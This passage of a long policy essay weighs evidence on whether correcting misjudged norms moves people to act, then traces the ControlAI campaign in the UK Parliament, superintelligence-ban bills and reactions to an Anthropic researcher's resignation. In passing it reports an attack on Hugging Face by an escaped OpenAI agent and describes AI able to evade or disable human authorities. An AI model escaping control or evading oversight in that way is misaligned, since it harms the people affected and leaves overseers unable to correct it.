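3. A randomly chosen half of the men saw a chart of how their group had answered. The rest saw nothing.
4. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would send her openings for jobs outside the home.

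Of the men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that 63% did. Among those who saw the chart, 32.0% signed their wives up for the job service, compared with 23.5% of those who didn't. Signing up meant giving up a small gift card.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and matched answers from 381 of them to the original experiment. Of those who had seen the chart, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. The share who said their wives had interviewed for one was 5.8% in the chart group and 1.1% among the others. For employment outside the home, the shares were 9.4% and 7.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. All these figures rely on the husbands' reports. The service itself may also have led to some of the later job-seeking, since more wives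 in the chart group were receiving it.

The chart seemed to matter most to men who had guessed too low. Among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among the 126 who had, sign-ups showed no clear change, going from 30.9% to 28.2%. If the chart had worked only by reminding men of the subject, it should have raised sign-ups in both groups. But the difference between the chart's effects on the two groups is not statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

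Two further checks make this the strongest case for norm correction. The first tested whether men were hiding opposition to women working. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment, which conceals each person's answer. It put support at 80%, close to the 82% who expressed support when asked directly.

The other check took place during real hiring. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in shopping malls. Some of the women first read that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. About 33% of these women chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the others, and about 26% turned up for it, compared with 15%.

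The rise in sign-ups suggests that at least some of the men had misjudged their neighbours. A man who had the right impression of his neighbours but expressed it badly as a number would have learned little from the chart. The statistical objection to pluralistic ignorance could still explain part of the men's error, because people may be cautious about percentages. If they halve the log-odds, a true share of 87% becomes a guess of 72%.

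The average man already thought that most of the room agreed with him, but he guessed that 37% opposed women working and learned that only 13% did. Advocates may therefore not need to show that people worried about AI feel outnumbered. A worried official who knows that most of her colleagues agree with her might still speak more readily if she learned how few disagree.

The chart worked even though the men saw it privately, on their own phones, which created no common knowledge. A husband can sign his wife up whether or not other husbands do the same that week, but a private chart might have no effect on a lawmaker who will speak only if enough colleagues join her.

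The result also depends on which opinion the researchers ask about. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. They too underestimated support for women working, but the pattern differed markedly for questions about how women's work affects the family. Similarly, officials could underestimate how many colleagues worry about AI and still judge correctly how many would vote to restrict it.

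### Americans who doubted climate change

The team behind the 125-country climate survey had earlier tried norm correction on 6,000 American adults. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) told one group that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and another that 79% think people in the United States should try. A control group learned neither figure. Each person then divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights climate change. The researchers carried out the choices of 25 randomly selected people, so the money was real, but each person was unlikely to have to give any up.

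Learning that 62% try to fight global warming raised the average donation by $12 (about 5%), and learning that 79% think people should do so raised it by $16 (about 6%). Both messages also slightly increased support for climate policies, by 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations. Neither clearly raised people's stated willingness to volunteer, protest or contact government officials. Andre and colleagues suggest that activism may be harder to change because it demands more of people, and that people may feel less need to protest when they learn that many others care.

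Learning that 62% of Americans try to fight climate change had the largest effect on people who doubted the danger. It raised donations by $39 among those who did not believe that humans are the main cause, and by $24 among those who were not worried. It had no clear effect on people who were worried or who accepted that humans were responsible, although about three quarters of them could have given at least $25 more. The difference between these groups was weaker for the message about what people should do. The researchers had not chosen these comparisons as main tests in advance.

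The extra money came mostly from people with less conviction, who may have gone along with the majority. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach sceptics, but it fits poorly with the advocates' explanation of why people stay silent. If pluralistic ignorance had been holding back people who cared about the climate, they should have given more once they learned how many others cared. A similar campaign on AI might make unworried officials take more interest without leading the worried ones to speak.

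In Riyadh, by contrast, the chart had about the same effect among men who already supported women working as it did in the full sample, so those men did act on a view they held. Sign-ups also rose among the 65 men who opposed women working, from about 11% to 22%, but that group was too small to rule out chance.

### Corrected beliefs, unchanged behaviour

The climate experiment most relevant to people's silence found very little effect. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reminded 3,653 people in 11 countries of their guesses about how many people in their country believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. Half of them then learned the true share, which ranged from 71% in Indonesia to 88% in Brazil.

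Among people who held this belief themselves, being told the true figure raised willingness to express an opinion on climate change to strangers by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The range of plausible effects includes zero. People did not become more willing to change how they live, more likely to think the government should prioritize climate change, or more confident that their fellow citizens could prevent the harm together. All of these outcomes were attitudes or stated intentions.

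The participants may not have fully accepted the correction. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, the message raised believers' estimates of the consensus by about 11 points, from about 64%, which still left them well below the true 88%. Geiger and colleagues also note that their message was about what causes climate change, while most of the outcomes were about what to do. They add that some earlier experiments used invented figures that were more impressive than real polls, which may have made correction look more effective than it is.

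Other research points the same way:

- A test of many climate messages in 63 countries, by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), included one about public agreement that climate change is a global emergency. According to Geiger and colleagues, it had no effect on outcomes beyond the belief it targeted.
- *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* describes experiments by Weikertová and colleagues (2024) in which people read that meatless diets were becoming more common. This changed their view of the trend but hardly changed their preference for vegetarian meals, which rose by 0.07 standard deviations. Telling people that worry about AI is growing could fail in the same way.

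The largest body of evidence comes from health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised trials with 85,759 participants. On average, messages about what other people do or approve of improved health behaviour by about 0.1 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish successful trials than failures, which inflates the average, and the effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for this. The effect was not significantly larger for any particular type of message, delivery method or area of health.

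This is a serious reason for caution when planning a campaign, but it doesn't show that correcting a false belief is useless. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that few of the trials checked whether participants' perceptions had changed. Some messages may have failed because people ignored or disbelieved them, and others because the recipients had not misjudged the norm. Flecke told the University of Innsbruck that some of the interventions had worked and that researchers still need to find out why.

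A review of anti-smoking programmes was more favourable. According to The Communication Initiative, programmes that corrected misperceptions had effects about 0.20 standard deviations larger than those that did not. The difference was 0.23 for teaching people to resist social pressure and 0.35 for using role models. The Communication Initiative also reports that the review accepted studies without full random assignment, which may have inflated the effects. If the ranking applies to politics, a respected colleague who speaks first may have more influence than a survey result.

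Converting the main results to a common scale makes them easier to compare.

| Who learned what others think | Outcome | Kind of outcome | Approximate effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Saudi husbands (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Signing a wife up for a job service | Act | 0.20 |
| 6,000 Americans (Andre and colleagues) | Donating to a climate charity | Act, with a small chance of paying | 0.08 to 0.11 |
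| The same Americans | Support for climate policies | Attitude | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| The same Americans | Political activism | Stated intention | No clear effect |
| Climate believers in 11 countries (Geiger and colleagues) | Expressing an opinion to strangers | Stated intention | 0.05, possibly zero |
| People in 89 health trials (Papakonstantinou and colleagues) | Healthier behaviour | Act | 0.1, or none after correction for unpublished failures |

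### Speaking up is harder than acting alone

Telling people what others think has most clearly changed behavior when they could act without confronting anyone, as when a husband fills in a form or a donor moves a slider. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller describes an Australian study by Wenzel, who found that taxpayers underestimated how strongly others supported honest tax returns. Tax documents showed that the taxpayers he corrected then claimed fewer deductions than those he did not.

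Speaking in front of others has been much harder to change. The students whom Chernoff and Davison corrected about sexual risk changed their private behaviour but did not talk about sexual risk more often. Miller also describes work by De Souza and Schmader on men who underestimated how far other men approved of standing up for women. Correcting this mistake did not make the men readier to intervene when a woman faced sexism. Seeing someone else intervene seemed to make them more comfortable doing so.

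One reason may be fear of the few who disagree. Suppose a lawmaker thought 40 of her 100 colleagues would scorn a warning about extinction, then learns that only 10 would. If one of those 10 is her committee chair, speaking up may be no safer than before. A husband in Riyadh could also face disapproving neighbours, but he didn't have to raise the subject with them.

The Princeton discussion groups that reduced drinking both corrected students' beliefs about what their peers thought and had them talk about it. Miller adds that the reduction was largest among those most vulnerable to social influence, which suggests that the discussions weakened the norm's influence on them. This was a much stronger treatment than showing people a single sentence with a percentage. The reduction was also measured from the students' own reports of their drinking.

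For AI, the experiments therefore better support a campaign for quiet acts, such as signing a confidential letter or voting for a bill, than one that expects worried officials to start making speeches.

### When the true figure discourages people

A correction can also reduce the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Andre and colleagues warn of this, citing a 2007 study by Wesley Schultz and colleagues in which Californian households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the message to show approval prevented the increase.

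Neither of the large experiments clearly showed that people do less for a cause after learning it has less support than they thought. Americans who had overestimated how many others cared about the climate did not give less after learning the truth, and the small drop among Saudi overestimators could be chance. But most people in both studies had guessed too low, so they learned that support was higher than they had thought.

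That may not be true of AI. In 2023, Americans overestimated how many others expected extinction within ten years, so correcting them would have made the fear seem less common. A campaigner can avoid this by quoting a poll that counts mild concern, but an opponent can just as truthfully quote one that counts only people who think extinction is likely. The figures may have little effect on people who have heard both.

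### When correction works

No experiment described here varied the conditions for success one at a time, so they have to be inferred by comparing studies that differ in many ways.

Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on correcting people's beliefs about what others think mixed, but conclude that correction tends to work best when those beliefs are far off. In Riyadh, men who raised their estimates more were more likely to choose the job service. But a large error is not enough. Brazilians underestimated the climate consensus by 21 points, close to the 24 points in Riyadh, and Geiger's message still had little effect. The Americans who gave more to the climate charity had been wrong by only 10 to 17 points on average.

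The figure should also describe people whose approval matters to the recipient. In Riyadh these were neighbours, although the chart worked about as well for men who knew few people in the room. The women in the hiring experiment read about men's opinions, not other women's, because they had to fear men's disapproval. A Republican lawmaker may therefore care little about what Americans in general think of AI but a great deal about what Republican primary voters or her party's leaders think. Sharing an identity with the group was not always enough, since Geiger's participants identified strongly with their countries and most of the outcomes still didn't change.

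People who learn what others think should have something easy to do at once, and it should match what they learned. Bursztyn and colleagues told men that their neighbours supported women working, then immediately offered them a way to help their wives find work. Someone who learns that most people worry about AI has no equally obvious next step. She could write to a politician, but she hasn't learned whether others approve of doing so. Geiger and colleagues suggest telling people what others do about climate change instead of what they believe, but warn that this may backfire where few people act.

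Finally, people have to believe the correction. The men in Riyadh had reason to trust it because they had just seen the others in the room fill in the same survey. An official who had sat through years of hearings in which nobody mentioned extinction would find it harder to accept that most of her colleagues fear it. Miller writes that people rarely move all the way to the true figure, and that they accept it more easily when told how they came to be wrong. The official might need to hear that her colleagues are silent for the same reason she is. She would probably also trust a survey by the legislature's own research staff more than one by a campaign group, although none of these experiments compared sources.

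### An experiment with citizens

None of these studies concerns AI risk. No well-known experiment seems to have told people how many others fear extinction from AI and then recorded what they did, although a smaller or unpublished one may exist. The study of AI adoption recommended correcting misperceived norms, but as a way to increase acceptance of AI. Trials of warnings about AI test the effect of arguments, which can convince people without telling them what others think.

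An experiment with American adults could follow the Saudi design closely:

1. The researchers run the survey of concern and second-order beliefs outlined earlier. It shows whether people misjudge each other at all, and provides true figures to report. If people's guesses are accurate, there is nothing to correct and the experiment stops here.
2. They recruit a new random sample. Each person says how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival, guesses how many others are concerned, and guesses how many would disapprove of someone who raised the subject.
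3. They divide the sample at random. A norm group learns the true answers to both guesses. An argument group reads a short warning from an AI scientist that says nothing about public opinion. A control group reads a true figure about pet ownership.
4. Everyone chooses between a $5 gift card and sending a message about AI to their representative in Congress. People write the message themselves, so those who want faster progress can take part too. Readers who don't know which group a message came from record whether it mentions extinction.
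5. Four months later, the researchers ask everyone to guess again, and whether they have talked about the danger with anyone.

The argument group is needed because a figure about public concern also reminds people of the danger. If the scientist's warning produces as many messages about extinction as that figure does, learning what others think may have had no additional effect.

The main test should include only people who were concerned from the start and underestimated how many others were, since these are the people pluralistic ignorance could be keeping quiet. If most of the extra messages come from people who were unconcerned at the start, the correction has changed minds or encouraged conformity, as it may have among American climate sceptics. That result would give little support to the advocates' explanation.

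This test requires a large sample. Suppose 10% of the control group write about extinction, compared with 13% of people told the true figure. The researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only 40% of adults are both concerned and mistaken about others, the researchers would need about 4,400 in each group, or more than 13,000 in total. A study of 1,000 people could easily miss an effect that would matter in a national campaign.

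### An experiment with legislators

Members of Congress are too few and too exposed for a trial of this kind, but the 50 American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members between them. Legislators talk to one another, so a member who received the true figure would soon pass it on. The researchers would therefore have to assign whole legislatures at random instead of individuals:

1. A nonpartisan organisation that legislators already trust adds a few questions to a general survey. Members say whether they fear extinction from AI and whether they would think less of a colleague who raised it in a hearing. They also guess how their colleagues answered. The invitation doesn't mention AI.
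2. The researchers assign each legislature to one of three treatments. In some, every member receives a confidential letter with the survey's true figures on AI. In others, members receive the same letter and someone also reads the figures aloud at a meeting of the whole chamber. In the remainder, the letter is about road repairs.
3. Some weeks later, a short second survey asks members to guess again, to check that they read and believed the letter.
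4. For the rest of the session, coders who don't know which legislature received which treatment search speeches, bills and press releases for warnings about extinction or loss of control over AI.

If the confidential letter leads more members to speak, misjudging their colleagues' views was holding them back. If only the public reading works, they were probably waiting for common knowledge. If members correct their guesses under both treatments and still say nothing, they have other reasons for silence, as in the second imaginary parliament.

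The hardest part would be getting an accurate figure to report. At Jacobson and colleagues' response rate, only about three members of a typical legislature would reply. The researchers would have to pool answers from many states, and a member could reasonably doubt that the pooled figure described her own colleagues. Repeated reminders would help, because the researchers could check whether members who replied late were less worried than those who replied at once.

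The experiment could also detect only a large effect. If 4% of legislators would have raised the danger anyway (roughly the share of Congress that seems to take AGI seriously in public), that would be about 100 people in each treatment group. A 10% increase would add only ten more, which a single hearing in one state could produce by chance. A doubling would be much easier to recognise.

Whoever runs the survey should promise in advance to publish the result, whatever it is. If six in ten legislators are worried, learning this may encourage them to speak. If only one in ten are, they will learn that few of their colleagues share their worry, and some who would have spoken may decide not to.

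## Public statements on AI risk as tests: the UK Parliament and September 2026

Nobody has run the experiment with legislators, but campaigners have done something similar without a control group. They have published statements about extinction risk, collected signatures and watched who signed next. If pluralistic ignorance was keeping people quiet, each visible group of signatories should have led more people to sign. Other things changed at the same time, so these campaigns can't settle the question, but they make some explanations less likely.

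### Two statements

The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This gave others an authority to cite. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how she used the statement as a policy adviser at ControlAI. If she told parliamentarians that AI could cause extinction, they would probably ask how, and she felt she lacked the standing to convince them. She showed them the list of signatories instead. Some were surprised, and one or two remarked that Bill Gates was on it. She could then explain what the signatories were worried about.

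The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not. The Labour MP Alex Sobel evidently signed the statement, since he writes in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he had recently signed an open letter proposing an international prohibition.

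The 2023 statement made it easier to mention extinction without sounding like a crank, and the 2025 statement made it easier to call for a ban. But lawmakers could learn little from either about what other lawmakers thought. When ControlAI began its campaign in Britain, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

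### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 directly to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. According to ControlAI, 42% of the people in this sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a four-sentence statement. The first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In the others, supporters praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

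Before the campaign began, ControlAI showed this statement to some staff and MPs. They all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed it.

ControlAI divides the growth in supporters into three phases. The first ten were the hardest to win, because signing seemed riskier when hardly anyone else had. The number then grew steadily to about 40 or 50 as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and growth accelerated. A threshold model would predict something like this. But this is ControlAI's own account, and the group had reason to see such a pattern because it had planned from the start for support to eventually spread by itself.

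The totals published at different times allow a rough check. The first figure in the table depends on García Martínez's report that one in three of the roughly 70 lawmakers briefed by then had signed.

| Date | Supporters | New supporters per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | About 4 |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |

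Recruitment sped up in the second half of 2025, then slowed at about the time ControlAI was writing that its message was spreading "faster and faster". At the end of July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125", though this may have been an older count. By then ControlAI had begun to argue for a ban and was expanding abroad, so it may have spent less time collecting names. It may also have run out of lawmakers who were easy to persuade.

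Of the 125 supporters in May 2026, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Nothing has happened in Britain on the scale of the first imaginary parliament, where all 60 worried lawmakers ended up speaking.

### How it compares with other campaigns

The most detailed evaluation of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They compared the campaign with eight other British ones and concluded that ControlAI deserves more funding. Their evaluation is not independent, since they disclose that both of them belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

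They rank ControlAI among the fastest campaigns they found. About three of its staff worked on the British Parliament, starting with no contacts there. The campaign won 125 supporters in 16 months, or nearly eight a month. Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, or fewer than four a month.

Counting only MPs changes the ranking. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, a monthly rate more than twice ControlAI's. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which campaigned for a climate law, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion in three and a half years. That was 64% of the Commons, although signing such a motion commits an MP to very little.

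Both of those campaigns had large advantages. A poll had found 61% of the public in favour of a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was real when the Big Ask started in 2005. ControlAI did well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but the comparison doesn't explain why people signed. If anything, the Big Ask looks more like a campaign that uncovered an existing majority.

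### Hidden worry or new worry?

The failed prediction is the best evidence that pluralistic ignorance played some part. People who worked in Parliament expected nobody to sign, but about a third of the lawmakers briefed in the first months did. The insiders had misjudged a norm, specifically how their colleagues would react to the word "extinction" when asked to sign. But they could have been wrong about this even if few of those colleagues had ever worried about AI.

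García Martínez's account of the early briefings suggests that few had. She estimates that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of them had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, writes that the group often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence and who leave the meeting as supporters. These lawmakers can't have been hiding a fear of those risks before the briefing, so it gave them the belief as well as a chance to state it.

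Lawmakers who signed without a briefing are more likely to have been privately worried already. Among politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% later signed, according to lgonza. If there were 160 such meetings, each with one politician, about 78 of those politicians signed, and the other 45 or so supporters signed by email or before their meeting began. Some of those 45 may have been worried for years and only needed to see that others had signed, while others may have thought little about AI and trusted a colleague who recommended the campaign.

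The success rate of ControlAI's briefings also rose. By May 2025, the group had won over one in three of the lawmakers it had met. To reach 48.5% overall a year later, it must have won over about six in ten of those it met in between, or fewer if some of the earlier contacts took months to decide. The growing list of supporters could explain the rise if lawmakers were waiting for others to join first. A more practised speaker could also explain it, as could introductions from supporters, who probably recommended colleagues likely to agree.

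Constituents' emails seem to have contributed less, at least directly. Andrea reports more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers through ControlAI's website. lgonza counts just over 10,000 emails from British subscribers and attributes between five and ten signatures to those emails. However, the emails increased mainly in the second half of 2025, when recruitment was fastest. An MP who had received 20 letters about superintelligence might have been readier to accept a meeting, and ControlAI would then have counted her signature as a result of the briefing. ControlAI itself says the emails made the problem more salient to MPs.

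News about AI changed too. ControlAI acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt existing laws, and that the speed of progress made the issue feel immediate. In July 2026, Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords and is a member there, told Ahmed how little coverage she had seen of an attack by an escaped OpenAI agent on the company Hugging Face. That attack can't have persuaded the 125 people who had signed by May, but the deepfakes and the speed of progress could have. Both would have affected many lawmakers at once, whether or not they noticed their colleagues signing.

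### Is signing cheap?

Lawmakers may have risked little by supporting ControlAI's statement. Its opening sentence reports what scientists and company heads have said, so a signatory doesn't strictly claim that AI could kill everyone. A Labour MP could also say that she was only asking her own government to keep its promise. García Martínez prefers signatures to kind words as evidence of support, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that her ideas are stupid. That is reasonable, and signatures are better evidence than the private praise Soares received for his book. But lawmakers can also sign out of politeness, to end a meeting.

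Support is more convincing when the supporter later does something harder. In March 2026, Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in favour of banning superintelligence. If most of them came from the 93 Westminster supporters, most of those supporters took a much stronger position than the one they first endorsed.

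Peers provide a rough test of whether fear of voters had kept lawmakers quiet. They sit for life and never face an election, so if that fear had kept many MPs quiet, peers should have signed far more readily. Peers made up 35% of the people briefed and about 37% of the supporters, while MPs made up 42% of the people briefed and about 37% of the supporters. Peers were therefore somewhat more likely to sign, but the difference is small. This comparison does not test for other deterrents, such as the risk of annoying party leaders, which peers also have to consider if they hope for a government post.

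The briefings combined several treatments that the experiments on norms tested separately. Lawmakers heard an argument about AI and saw which experts agreed with it. They often saw newspaper articles and a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. They may have heard which colleagues had signed. At the end, the adviser asked them to do one simple thing. This request matters, as an early briefing showed when one parliamentarian interrupted to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

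ControlAI could separate some of these influences in countries where it is just starting. In Canada, one member of its staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Before the briefing, each lawmaker could write on a card how worried she is about extinction from AI and how many of her colleagues she thinks are worried. ControlAI could then show half of the lawmakers, chosen at random, the names of colleagues who have signed, and show the rest only the names of experts. With 160 briefings, the test would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in the share who sign from 40% to 62%. The cards alone would still show how many signatories had been worried beforehand.

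### From signatures to a bill

The campaign has brought extinction into parliamentary debate. In December 2025, MPs began calling in speeches and articles for a ban on superintelligence. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate by asking the government to protect humanity from risks "including extinction", and said there might be only five years to act (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt began by thanking ControlAI for its support, then asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

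Those who disagreed also spoke openly. In the second debate, Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer like Hunt, hoped the minister would confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence]" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A peer worried about AI risk who listened to both debates would have learned that she had allies and who her opponents were.

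An MP opening another debate on AI safety thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help and urged colleagues to read its briefing, according to Westminster Brief. Groups like PauseAI may have caused some of the change that ControlAI attributes to its own meetings.

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains how it would work:

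- It would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible for it.
- The government would monitor and restrict work that could lead to such systems.
- Anyone who broke the ban would commit a crime, with large fines or imprisonment as possible penalties.
- Ministers would have to seek an international agreement for a global ban.

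The definition depends on what a system can do to human authority, not on how intelligent it is. This suits the argument about national security, but a court would have to judge a capability that perhaps nobody has seen in use.

The bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills rarely succeed without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use these bills to draw attention to an issue. In their letter of 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government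 replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament had set the bill's second reading for 13 November.

That list includes many former ministers and retired officials, as did the group who publicly praised Soares's book. Serving ministers can't normally support a bill the government opposes, whatever they believe, so a survey of their colleagues' fears would not free them to sign.

Ministers also hear far more from AI companies and their allies than from ControlAI. By lgonza's count, the companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, so the difference doesn't show that it tried and failed to meet ministers. But 125 names could accumulate without much change in what ministers were hearing.

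By late autumn the government had moved some way towards the campaigners' concerns but had not accepted their remedy. In October it still couldn't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, the first on the subject in the Commons chamber according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

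On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". He announced four principles, none of them a ban, which he planned to take into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

Burnham also explained what had prompted him. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he quoted a letter he had just received from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He added that leading AI companies had told him that someone needed to intervene. This sounds more like a response to new information about AI than to a discovery about what MPs think. But politicians have reasons to credit experts rather than lobbyists, and two years of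 campaigning may have made it easier for him to say such things.

### Coxon's resignation

The same day Sobel introduced his bill, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win, according to Common Dreams.

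Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but his warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Several members of Congress responded by the following afternoon. Most of the members Axios and Common Dreams name had already spoken or acted on AI.

| Member of Congress | Response to the resignation | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
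| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators | Had announced the ban on 3 September |
| Greg Casar, Democratic representative | Called for hearings and for Congress to pass the ban | Had joined Sanders in proposing it the week before |
| Ted Lieu, Democratic representative | Renewed his call for an AI "kill switch" | Had signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
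| Don Beyer, Democratic representative | Hoped the warnings would help his colleagues understand the need for regulation | His wording suggests he was already convinced |
| Chris Murphy, Democratic senator | Accused companies of racing to build "a death machine" | Unclear |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed | Known for wanting to beat China in AI |

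Sanders's announcement was not a response to Coxon's resignation, although it is the easiest to mistake for one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) dates it to five days before Coxon resigned, the same day OpenAI released a powerful new model. Sobel's bill can't have been a response either, since ControlAI had announced it the day before the resignation. The British letter of 11 September is a less clear case. It came three days after the resignation, when some lawmakers had probably already agreed to sign and others may have been reacting to the news.

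Of the six, Cruz seems the most likely to have changed his public position, because he had been one of Washington's loudest advocates of winning the race with China. But he may have voiced similar fears before, and wanting guardrails is compatible with wanting to win. None of the six is a clear example of a member speaking about the danger for the first time. Solender reported that dozens of members called for urgent action that month, and there were probably some clear examples among them.

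Anyone could easily test whether members were responding to each other or to Coxon by repeating the analysis in *What Washington Says About AGI* for September to December 2026. This would show how many of the 151 members who had said nothing substantial about AI had since spoken, and when. If they were responding to each other, the first to speak should be followed by members with ties to them, such as those from the same state or committee. Remarks made in response to Coxon should instead come in one burst, without following those ties.

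Even then, it would be hard to tell what the resignation had changed. Coxon told members of Congress what people at AI companies believe, which may have corrected the mistake about experts that Soares thinks is common in Washington. He did not tell them what other members believe, so he could not have directly corrected any mistake about their colleagues.

Axios points out that many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar warnings for years. That slightly favours common knowledge as an explanation for the effect of Coxon's warning. It had 142 million views, so each member of Congress could be confident that colleagues had seen it too, and raising it no longer meant introducing a strange subject. But Congress was already uneasy about the attack on Hugging Face, so Coxon may have had more effect than his predecessors because events had made his claims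 more plausible. An employee who gives up his job also provides stronger evidence of sincerity than a chief executive who keeps his. Polls from the same weeks found widespread concern among voters, but they can't show how much of it Coxon caused.

### What came of it

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate, which was then working on a framework for governing AI (ARI, 2026). They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and that summer's incidents, and asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of AI companies. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Such visible agreement across parties might reassure a nervous lawmaker, although the letter's demands were much more moderate than a ban.

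Sanders and Casar presented their full bill a week later. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of increasingly powerful AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the cabinet (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty".

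Before the bill's release, Pinsent Masons judged that it was unlikely to progress because it ran against the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. The bill's two sponsors had also made up their minds before Coxon resigned. The bill therefore shows that two members who were already speaking out were willing to go further, but not that silent members had come forward.

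Many of the members who called for action in September could not have delivered it alone. The day after the resignation, one critic quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that the Senate's technology committee had no AI hearings planned for the next four months. By early December, Congress had apparently not passed any law restricting the development of superintelligence. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes that both houses set up a special committee on the danger of AI that automates its own development, where worried members could question companies under oath and on the record.

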